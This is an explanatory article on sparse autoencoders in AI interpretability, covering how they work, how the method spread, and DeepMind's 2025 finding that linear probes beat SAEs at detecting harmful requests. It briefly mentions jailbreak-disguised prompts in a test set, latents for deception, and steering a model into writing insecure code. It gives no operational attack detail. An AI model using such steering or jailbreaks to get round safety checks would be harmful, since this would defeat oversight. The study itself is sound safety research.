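# The rise and retreat of sparse autoencoders in AI interpretability: herding or learning from evidence?

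## What sparse autoencoders are and what they were meant to do

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can name. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal parts. SAEs spread quickly after 2023, and in March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving them lower priority. People disagree about whether researchers adopted the method, and later dropped it, because of evidence or because others were doing the same. Judging that requires knowing what an SAE computes and how to tell whether it works.

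### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Interpretability researchers mostly treat a list of n numbers as an arrow in n-dimensional space, with a direction and a length.

As Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out, researchers can record every neuron in a neural network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the result on any input. But single neurons rarely have one meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In an older vision model, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.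 Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and an observer learns very little from seeing one fire.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. A feature here is a concept that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but if the angles can be slightly smaller, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n. The drawback is interference, since an active feature looks like faint activity in every feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

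A two-dimensional example shows how a network can benefit from storing more features than it has dimensions, despite the interference between them, if the features seldom occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places three features in a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart. The dot product of the activation with a feature's direction gives a reading of that feature. If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the three readings are 2, −1 and −1. Replacing negative numbers with zero, an operation called ReLU, leaves the correct values of 2, 0 and 0. If all three features are active with equal strength, however, they cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can tell whether all three are active or none are.

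Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn such arrangements in training. They had networks pass five artificial features, of unequal importance, through two dimensions and rebuild them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues conjectured that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger and sparser ones, but wrote that it was very unclear how far the toy results would apply to real networks.

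Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they may seem. Shi and colleagues note that if two features at right angles are both rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features even though their directions still do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons even in networks they had forced to have no superposition. In 2026 other researchers challenged the superposition hypothesis itself. The definition of "feature" is also unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and worked with the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admitted that this definition was slightly circular.

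### How an SAE works

If the hypothesis is right, each activation is a sum of a few feature directions from a long list, and one might recover the list by looking for directions that add up to the activations when combined a few at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) makes this argument and identifies the task with sparse dictionary learning, a problem studied since the 1990s. An SAE is a way to attempt it with little computation.

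*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard form of a sparse autoencoder, which has two steps and a training objective. The symbols here are slightly simpler than the paper's.

Encoder: h = ReLU(Wx + b)

Decoder: x̂ = Dh + c

Loss: L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The input x is one activation, a list of n numbers from a chosen layer. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of offsets b, and sets negative results to zero. This gives h, a list of m non-negative numbers, where m is usually at least several times n. Each entry of h is the strength of one latent. The columns of the matrix D are the dictionary, one direction per latent. The decoder multiplies each column by its latent's strength, then adds the results and a fixed offset c to get x̂, the reconstruction of x.

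In the loss, ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The term ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the latents' strengths, and the researcher chooses λ to set how heavily the loss weights that sum. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make L small on average over a very large set of recorded activations. It also keeps each column of D at length one, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns, without making the latents any sparser.

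For example, suppose the dictionary consists of the three directions from before, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), the activation is (2, 0.3), and the offsets are zero. If the encoder uses the same three directions as its weights, its readings are 2, −0.74 and −1.26. ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, so only the first latent is active. The reconstruction is (2, 0), the squared error is 0.3² = 0.09, and the penalty is 2λ. The table compares this with two other sets of latents that a differently trained encoder might produce.

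| Latents | Reconstruction | Squared error | Sum of latents | Loss at λ = 0.1 | Loss at λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.09 | 2.00 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| (2.17, 0.35, 0) | (2, 0.3) | 0 | 2.52 | 0.25 | 1.01 |
| (1.8, 0, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 0.13 | 1.80 | 0.31 | 0.85 |

With a low penalty, the exact reconstruction with two active latents has the lowest loss of the three. With a high penalty, the last row has the lowest loss, with one latent active and the leftover 0.3 counted as error. The activation alone is not enough to determine whether it came from two features or from one feature plus some noise. The researcher's choice of penalty determines whether the SAE represents it as one feature or two.

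The last row also shows a known defect called shrinkage. The penalty lowers the first latent to 1.8, although 2 would fit better. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes several designs that avoid this bias. For example, a TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest latents for each input. A transcoder has the same sparse middle as an SAE, but it approximates a step of the model's computation by predicting a layer's output from that layer's input, instead of reconstructing the model's state at one point.

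Bricken and colleagues gave two reasons for using such a simple encoder instead of older dictionary learning algorithms, which search more thoroughly for the best sparse sum. First, an SAE can handle very large datasets (they trained theirs on 8 billion activations). Second, a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself could not extract, because the model has only similarly simple operations to work with.

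With a good dictionary, Bricken and colleagues wrote, a researcher could watch for a particular feature while the model runs, change the model's behaviour predictably by raising or lowering that feature, or show that the model had used a given property of the text in producing an answer. This required that people could understand what makes each latent active and what effect it has, and that the latents together accounted for a good part of what the layer does. They declined to take a side on whether models are really made of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

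### Naming the latents and scoring the result

Training produces thousands or millions of latents, each identified only by a number. To label one, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and look for what they share. Bricken and colleagues labelled one latent "Arabic script" and then checked the label against the full range of the latent's activity. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. The share was 98% where the latent was strongly active but only 25% where it was barely active, so a person who read only the top examples would overestimate how specific the latent is to Arabic script.

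The method also has worse problems. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that people tend to find the concepts they expect, and that top examples suggest plausible interpretations even for arbitrarily chosen directions. In one study they cite, annotators gave the same direction quite different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from.

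People can't read through millions of latents, so language models now name most of them. In Karvonen and colleagues' procedure, a model is given passages that activate a latent and writes a short description of it. A judge model then uses the description to predict which passages in a new set activate the latent and which are random. The share it gets right is the latent's interpretability score. This score measures how well the description fits the latent, but doesn't show whether the language model under study uses the latent's direction.

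Two other scores, the reconstruction error and the average number of latents active per token (L0), come straight from training. Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing SAEs over a range of L0 from about 20 to 200. Lowering L0 tends to raise the reconstruction error, so papers usually plot one against the other. For years, researchers considered a new SAE design better if it reconstructed activations more accurately at the same L0.

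A small error in the activations may still do large damage to the model's predictions, so researchers also run the model with the reconstruction in place of the original activation. The "loss recovered" score compares the resulting next-token prediction loss with the loss when the activation is intact and when it is set to zero. If the loss is 3 with the intact activation, 10 with zeros and 3.35 with the reconstruction, the SAE has recovered 95%. Such percentages can make a reconstruction look better than it is, because setting a whole layer to zero is a very weak baseline. Sharkey and colleagues report that with reconstructions from a 16-million-latent SAE in place, OpenAI's GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

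### No list of true features

All of these scores are substitutes for checking whether the latents match the model's features, which nobody can do directly without a list of those features. The size of the dictionary doesn't show whether they match, because the researcher sets it. A good trade-off between error and sparsity doesn't show it either. Karvonen and colleagues observe that an SAE of unlimited width could in theory rebuild every activation perfectly with a single active latent and still explain nothing, because it would have one entry for each activation it had seen.

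One way around this is to test SAEs on artificial data whose true features are known. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, then checked whether popular scores rose as the SAEs came closer to recovering those directions. One score in *SAEBench*, a widely used set of tests, measures how well deleting a few latents removes an unwanted association, such as a profession classifier's reliance on gender. On this score, a perfect SAE, given 4,096 of the true directions and their exact strengths, ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

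Chanin also trained four close variants of one SAE design on a real model, Gemma 2 2B, three times each. Only 7 of 34 measurements distinguished the variants beyond chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Much of the published ranking of similar designs may therefore be noise. Comparisons between very different designs are more reliable, since the measurements agreed much better on those. The artificial data is also limited because it contains linear, sparse features by construction, and it is uncertain whether a real model has such features.

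*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, separates four claims that are easy to confuse: that an SAE recovers the true features, that its latents have accurate descriptions, that those latents correspond to computations the model performs, and that they help with some practical task. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. The last is the easiest to test, because a practical task has a right answer that does not depend on a theory of features. Researchers can also compare SAEs with other methods on the same task.

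### Linear probes and steering

The oldest competitor is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations for labelled examples. To detect harmful requests, a company could label several thousand requests as harmful or harmless, record the model's activations x for each, and fit a list of weights w and an offset a so that w·x + a is positive for the harmful requests and negative for the rest. Like a column of D, w is a direction in activation space, but the labels determine what it stands for.

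Labels let a probe target a chosen concept with little compute, but they also limit what it can find. Sharkey and colleagues note that probes can find only concepts that somebody was already looking for and could define well enough to label. They add that a probe detects correlation, so it may find a property in the activations even if the model never uses that property. An SAE is trained without labels, and people work out afterwards what its latents mean.

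Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations while it runs, so x becomes x + αv, where v is the direction and α the strength. A common way to obtain v is to average the activations on text that has some property, such as being in French, and subtract the average on text that lacks it. This method also requires researchers to choose the property in advance and have examples of it.

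An SAE can also supply the direction v. Raising latent i by α while keeping the reconstruction error fixed changes x to x + αdᵢ, where dᵢ is that latent's column in the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues did something similar to check their label for the Arabic latent, holding it at its highest observed value and sampling text from the model. Adding αdᵢ differs from ordinary steering only in where the direction comes from. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore argue that when the target is known beforehand, a fair test compares the SAE with a probe or a directly computed direction that has had the same information. These are its baselines, the simpler methods it must beat to show that it adds something. When nobody knows what to look for, a probe has no labels to learn from, but an SAE can still offer a list of candidates.

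## How the method spread, 2022 to early 2025

Sparse coding, the idea behind SAEs, came from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained an algorithm to rebuild patches of natural photographs by adding together a few small patterns from a learned set. It learned short edges and stripes at particular places and angles, similar to what single cells in the visual cortex respond to. Olshausen and Field had not built edges into the algorithm, so training it to use few patterns per patch seemed enough to find units the brain also uses.

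Researchers later tried related methods on artificial networks. Bricken and colleagues cite several studies of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that older language systems use to represent words, and one of these studies already used a sparse autoencoder. They also cite a team that applied dictionary learning to a 12-layer language model. In September 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* gave mechanistic interpretability researchers a specific reason to want such a method. Elhage and colleagues proposed dealing with superposition by using dictionary learning, training models that have no superposition, or combining the two approaches.

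### The interim report and its replications

Within months, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, tried dictionary learning and posted an interim research report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). They made artificial activations by adding together a few directions at a time from a known list, which had twice as many directions as the space had dimensions. Then they trained a simple autoencoder with a sparsity penalty on these activations. The columns of its dictionary nearly matched the true directions, though they had thought it might well reconstruct the activations accurately from the wrong ones. They measured the match by averaging each true direction's similarity to its closest column. This average stayed high as they varied the penalty by almost a factor of ten, and it fell only slowly as they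 made the dictionary up to eight times longer than the true list.

The method did less well on a real model, a small six-layer language model. The model's activations gave results so unlike those from the artificial data that the three researchers could not tell whether they had found its features. They published anyway so that others could start work. In 2023 they posted slides titled *Minor sparse coding update* on experiments from January and February. They wrote in *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* that they had had little time for the project.

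People outside Conjecture continued the work. The company's code was proprietary, so Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Smith and Robert Huben rebuilt parts of the experiment themselves. One result was the post *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, which reproduced the findings on artificial data and came with public code. It was preparation for SERI MATS (now MATS), a mentoring programme for newcomers to AI safety. According to the same post, Adam Shai and Anthropic's Trenton Bricken had each replicated the result too.

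### Two papers in the autumn of 2023

In September 2023 Cunningham, Smith and Huben published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* with Aidan Ewart and Sharkey, whose report the three had replicated. The five gave their affiliations as MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre, the non-profit research group EleutherAI, and Apollo Research, which Sharkey had co-founded after leaving Conjecture. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a later retrospective by the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, mistakenly places the team at Conjecture.

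They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, small open models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. A language model described each latent, then predicted the latent's activity from that description. The latent's score was the correlation between its predicted and real activity. SAE latents scored well above random directions and single entries of the activations. They also beat the directions found by two older statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). This lead shrank in deeper layers. By layer 4 ICA did about as well, and in the final layer the SAE was hardly better than the alternatives. Scores also varied widely between latents, and the first five in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

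Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the latents affected the model's output. They used a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, which the model should complete with "Bob". They ran the model on a copy of the sentence with a different name in Bob's place and recorded the latents. When they copied those values into the original run, a few latents at a time, the prediction moved towards the new name. They needed fewer latents than PCA directions to make the same change. The work appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023 and at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, in 2024.

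Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023. They studied a simpler language model than Pythia, with one layer and 512 neurons, but used 8 billion activations, far more than the roughly 7 million that Cunningham's team had used for the experiment with names. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and they studied one with 4,096 in detail. That dictionary had a "loss recovered" score of 79%, and the largest reached 94.5%.

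A human rater then scored latents and neurons for how clear and consistent their meaning was. The median latent scored 12, and the median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not form a guess about its meaning. In another test, Anthropic's model Claude used the description of a latent to guess which tokens the latent makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for chance. As a control, the team randomly shuffled the language model's weights and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the resulting latents responded to one token each, and the team could make little sense of the others. They concluded that the structure in the original latents came from the model's training and not from the text alone.

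Bricken and colleagues invited outside researchers to comment, and one of them, Neel Nanda, repeated the main experiment on a different one-layer model. He also found that a significant fraction of the latents were interpretable. But more than half of all the latents were almost never active, and nearly all of these had the same encoder direction, which he could not explain. Nanda published two trained SAEs, a tutorial and rough training code, so newcomers could look at latents without training an SAE themselves.

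### How independent the two teams were

The two teams ran their own experiments on different models, but they did not arrive at the method independently. Both started from *Toy Models of Superposition*. Bricken had commented on Conjecture's report before it came out, and had replicated part of it by the time Cunningham and Smith did. Anthropic's interpretability team announced in *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) that it was concentrating on dictionary learning, and thanked Sharkey and his co-authors for their comments.

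At that point Anthropic had not settled on autoencoders. The team had been using classic dictionary learning algorithms, and had borrowed Conjecture's similarity score to check them on artificial data. In the May update, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah listed several worries about those algorithms, all of which were reasons to prefer the autoencoder that Sharkey's team had used. But they had also found autoencoders more fragile and more sensitive to their settings.

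By October the team had chosen the autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues credited Sharkey and his colleagues with concentrating on SAEs when Anthropic was exploring them as one option among several, and described Cunningham's work as a parallel investigation. The two papers are largely independent tests of whether SAEs produce latents that people can name, so their agreement is meaningful evidence on that question. But their choice of method was closer to one decision than two, because the researchers had been reading and commenting on one another's work for most of a year.

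The teams later mixed further. By May 2024, Cunningham was listed as an Anthropic author. Sharkey moved from Apollo Research to Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. In the introduction to episode 41 of the podcast *AXRP*, Filan (2025) described Sharkey as best known for his early work on SAEs.

### Google DeepMind joins

Bricken and colleagues expected cost to be the next obstacle. They estimated that an SAE with 100 times as many latents as a layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters and could cost more to train than the model it was meant to explain. They added that much of mechanistic interpretability would now depend on a hard engineering problem of the kind leading AI companies are good at solving.

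In April 2024 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which Nanda had joined, published a progress update. The team said its two main goals were to train SAEs on larger models and to do more basic research on SAEs. It took the update's format from Anthropic's monthly updates, and several of the experiments checked Anthropic's advice on training. One experiment tested a way to revive dead latents, which stop responding to any input during training and so waste part of the dictionary. Anthropic had proposed reviving them with ghost grads, an extra term in the loss. DeepMind found that ghost grads worked worse than the older method of resetting dead latents, and became competitive only after the team modified them. The team also tried other recommendations from Anthropic's February update and adopted one setting.

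Most of these experiments compared one way of training SAEs with another. In one exception, the team tried to build steering directions out of SAE latents. These sometimes worked better than existing steering vectors, but in other cases the team struggled to make them work. The team had also tried SAEs on two kinds of toy model, hoping for a faster test bed with known answers, but found neither suitable.

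The same month, DeepMind published its first new design, the Gated SAE, to fix shrinkage (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*). A standard SAE uses one number to represent both whether a latent is active and how strongly. The Gated SAE computes these in separate parts of the encoder and penalises only the part that determines which latents are active. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, it needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction, and it eliminated the shrinkage.

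Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tested whether people could understand the new latents. Raters judged 342 latents without knowing which design each came from, and answered "no", "maybe" or "yes" to whether it was interpretable. When these answers were scored 0, 1 and 2, the Gated SAE averaged 0.13 higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The researchers concluded that the two designs were similarly interpretable. The raters were the researchers themselves and their colleagues, but they judged blind. That made the comparison more careful than most in these years, though it still compared SAEs only with other SAEs.

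DeepMind followed it with a simpler design, the JumpReLU SAE, in July. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe how it works. Each latent has its own threshold θ, which the SAE learns in training:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Loss: L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₀

With a threshold of 0.5, a reading of 0.3 becomes 0, but a reading of 1.8 stays 1.8. The term ‖h‖₀ is the number of active latents. The penalty for an active latent is the same whether its strength is 1 or 10, so it doesn't push the SAE to shrink that strength. Training relies on smooth slopes, but a count changes in jumps, so DeepMind used an approximate slope near each threshold.

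### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Anthropic showed in May 2024 that the method could be used on a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized model at the time, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. The largest was 256 times the size of the largest in *Towards Monosemanticity*, published less than eight months earlier. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active for a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. But 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, leaving about 12 million working latents.

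Many of the latents represented abstract ideas. Some responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. The team found latents for security flaws in code, for flattery and for deception. When they held the latent for security flaws at five times its highest observed value, Claude wrote a program with a memory error that it would normally have avoided. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into such latents, since a model can represent lying without telling lies. They claimed to have shown only that the latents were plausibly useful for safety.

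In one example, the team traced the steps by which Claude completed a statement about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They switched latents off one at a time to see which affected the answer, "Sacramento". The five with the largest effect stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers latent was among them even though it was only the 70th most active on the prompt. The team admitted that the example was somewhat cherry-picked and that the same procedure found less interesting latents for some other prompts.

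That week the company made one latent famous by letting anyone talk, for 24 hours, to a version of the model in which the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was turned up (Anthropic, *Golden Gate Claude*, 2024). Asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When Willison asked it to name a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", as he reported on a widely read programming blog (*Golden Gate Claude*, 2024). Anthropic wanted to show people what interpretability research could do, and explained that the change was neither an instruction to the model nor ordinary retraining. Anthropic did not compare the result with the obvious baseline, a steering direction computed from examples of text about the bridge.

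In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They used the TopK design to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. They also largely solved the problem of dead latents. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in some of their experiments. They reduced this to 7% in the largest SAE by initializing the encoder with the same directions as the decoder and adding a loss term that gives dead latents some of the remaining error to explain. Reconstruction error fell predictably as they used more compute.

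The SAE that set GPT-4 back to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power also recovered 98.2% of the loss. Because the same SAE looked poor on the first measure and excellent on the second, Gao and colleagues preferred to use the computing-power comparison.

Besides reconstruction, they tested whether SAEs had latents for 61 properties that they expected a good SAE to find, such as the language or sentiment of a text. For each property, they took the single latent that predicted it best. These latents predicted the properties better than the best single entries of the raw activations did. That is a weaker baseline than a linear probe, which can use all the entries at once.

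### What outsiders could use

Universities and independent researchers could not easily build on these results because Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are closed models, and training more than a few SAEs for an open model was expensive. DeepMind addressed this in August 2024 by releasing *Gemma Scope*, a large collection of JumpReLU SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models.

Figures from Lieberum and colleagues show why SAEs took so much computing and storage. On eight of Google's older TPU v3 chips, an SAE with 131,000 latents could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. At that speed, the 8 billion activations they used for such an SAE take about a day. But they first had to run the language model to produce the activations, which fill about 100 tebibytes of disk for one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model. DeepMind wanted SAEs at three places in every layer of the two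 smaller Gemma 2 models, which have 68 layers between them. With two dictionary sizes at each place, this came to more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the versions with different levels of sparsity.

In total, DeepMind used more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's flagship model of 2020, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. A probe or a steering vector takes almost no computing power or storage by comparison. Complete coverage was worth the extra computing because following a computation from layer to layer requires an SAE at each step. Earlier work on modern models had mostly covered a single layer.

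| Date | Work | Models studied | Latents in largest dictionary | What others received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M and 410M | 1,024 in the main comparison | Training code |
| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | One-layer model | 131,072 | Web pages for browsing latents |
| April 2024 | Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Up to Gemma 7B | About 131,000 | Outline of the code |
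| May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | About 34 million | Examples of what activates latents |
| June 2024 | Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small and GPT-4 | 16 million | Code, SAEs for GPT-2 small, a viewer |
| August 2024 | Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | About 1 million | All the SAEs |

After August 2024, a student with enough hardware to run Gemma 2 2B could download an SAE for any of its layers and use it. Lieberum and colleagues hoped outsiders would use the collection to test the method as well as apply it. They called SAEs an immature technique and listed open problems that included validating it, measuring its performance and finding real tasks where it helps.

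Other tools made the work easier still. The website Neuronpedia, which hosted the demonstration for *Gemma Scope*, lets people browse latents, see the passages that activate them and try steering. The open-source library SAELens provided code for training SAEs and loading released ones. By early 2025, *SAEBench*, the set of tests by Karvonen and colleagues, gave designers of new SAEs a common way to compare them. It also came with more than 200 trained SAEs.

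Training programmes supplied researchers to work on the method. MATS had already helped produce the Cunningham paper, and Nanda mentored many newcomers. agarriga attributes much of the method's popularity to Nanda's charisma and the number of enthusiastic young researchers he guided. This is a version of the argument that the field followed prestige.

### How large the field became

There are no reliable figures for the number of SAE papers per year up to early 2025, their share at interpretability workshops, or the number of people who worked on them, so any percentage given for SAEs' share of the field in 2024 is a guess. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues covers 138 studies, but it dates from 2026 and doesn't show how many existed a year or more earlier.

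By the spring of 2024, SAEs were central to interpretability work at two of the leading AI companies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Templeton and colleagues wrote that scaling SAEs was a major priority of Anthropic's interpretability team between October 2023 and May 2024. That team was also growing. In a 2024 update in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, it said it expected to expand substantially that year and into 2025, although not all the new staff would work on SAEs. At Google DeepMind, both of the interpretability team's main goals in April 2024 concerned SAEs. OpenAI had also trained one of the largest SAE dictionaries.

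Outside those companies, the evidence consists of scattered examples. An earlier entry in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* pointed readers to He, Ge and colleagues, who used SAEs to study a model trained to play the board game Othello. Goodfire built a way to steer Meta's open Llama 3 model with SAEs, and in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* it called them the most successful class of interpreter models so far. *A Gentle Introduction to Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a guide for technical readers, introduced them as the "current hot topic" in interpretability. In January 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap and colleagues, 2025) described SAEs as a popular tool but questioned what they were measuring.

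These descriptions come from people who were selling, teaching or studying SAEs, so they are better evidence of enthusiasm than of how many people worked on SAEs. Sharkey and colleagues' *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also from January 2025, had contributors from more than a dozen companies, universities and non-profit groups, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and Harvard. This gives a sense of how many institutions the method could reach, but the list covers mechanistic interpretability as a whole, and some contributors worked mainly on other methods.

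## Google DeepMind's decision to deprioritise SAEs

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 building SAEs, and mostly judged them against other SAEs. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and six colleagues at the company published *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*, an informal collection of short write-ups that they did not think suited to a paper. In the main one, linear probes outperformed SAEs on a practical task. Several of the eight researchers had designed the Gated and JumpReLU SAEs or built *Gemma Scope*, so they had an interest in the method's success.

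### The question and the prediction

Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs will ever help with ambitious goals, such as detecting whether a model is deceiving its trainers, they should already let researchers do something new. The case against SAEs depends heavily on this premise, and not everyone accepts it. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, Nanda said that a defender of SAEs could always reply that the method would catch up with probes in a year and overtake them a year later. He thought this might be true but was close to unfalsifiable.

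The team wanted a task that it could score objectively, that other people cared about, and that might favour SAEs. It chose to detect harmful intent, where the user asks for something harmful, whether or not the model refuses. The interesting cases are out of distribution, with prompts that differ in source or form from the training data.

Smith and colleagues did not expect SAEs to beat the linear probe on familiar data, since the probe learns from labels, but they thought a classifier built on a few SAE latents might hold up better on unfamiliar data. A linear probe has several thousand weights, which gives it plenty of room to learn spurious correlations, or accidental patterns in the training data. If the harmful examples all happened to be long, for instance, the probe might partly learn to measure length and then miss short harmful prompts. A classifier limited to a few latents has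 less room to learn such patterns. The team also assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and that a good SAE would have latents for these.

### The experiment

The team trained on harmful requests from HarmBench, a collection of test prompts for chatbots, and on harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The out-of-distribution set combined harmful requests from a different collection, toxic-sounding but harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and one of the company's own chat datasets.

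The team also disguised some of the prompts. It combined harmful requests with jailbreaks, texts people use to trick chatbots into complying. It also put harmful text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in a passage, to test whether a classifier merely reacted to alarming words. The out-of-distribution set used disguises that did not appear in training. The team used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples from the same sources, and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

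The classifiers used activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, where probes worked most reliably. Taking the highest activations across all the prompt's tokens worked best, but using only those at the marker that closes the user's turn worked about as well. Smith and colleagues suspect that the model gathers information about the prompt's harmfulness at that marker.

They compared the linear probe with the best single latent and with classifiers that used between 2 and 50 latents. They chose these latents in two ways: by taking those whose average activity differed most between harmful and harmless training prompts, and by fitting a classifier with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero and keeping the latents with nonzero weights. Both methods gave similar results.

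The score was the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Suppose three harmful prompts get readings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three harmless ones get 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful prompt has the higher reading in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

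### The results

The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. Single latents from the *Gemma Scope* SAEs did much worse and could not fit even the training data. With somewhere between 5 and 20 latents, the classifiers became nearly perfect on familiar prompts but, contrary to the team's prediction, lost more accuracy than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones.

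Smith and colleagues wondered whether they had used the wrong SAEs. *Gemma Scope*'s SAEs for chat models had been trained on ordinary training text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own replies, so they might lack latents for things that matter mainly in conversation. Fine-tuning these SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap overall, though in some cases the best single latent came close to the linear probe. They saw no clear further benefit from training new SAEs on chat data from scratch, resetting some of the latents before fine-tuning, or including the harmful prompts in the fine-tuning data. They found it curious that so many changes made so little difference, and thought their set-up might be too noisy to show the differences. The experiments therefore show that the obvious fixes were not enough, but give little evidence about which fix was best.

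The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. These probes are no more practical than ordinary ones, but they help locate the problem because they can use everything the SAE preserves.

| What the linear probe reads | Training set | Familiar held-out prompts | Out-of-distribution set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| *Gemma Scope* reconstructions | 0.00087 lower | 0.0018 lower | 0.048 lower |
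| Reconstructions after chat fine-tuning | 0.0013 lower | 0.0024 lower | 0.039 lower |

Using the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations barely lowers the probe's score on familiar prompts. On unfamiliar prompts, if the differences are in AUROC, the score falls to about 0.95. The probe then ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in 20, compared with one in 1,000 with the original activations. The SAE fails to reconstruct something that matters for recognising harmful intent, and a test on familiar prompts would hardly have revealed this.

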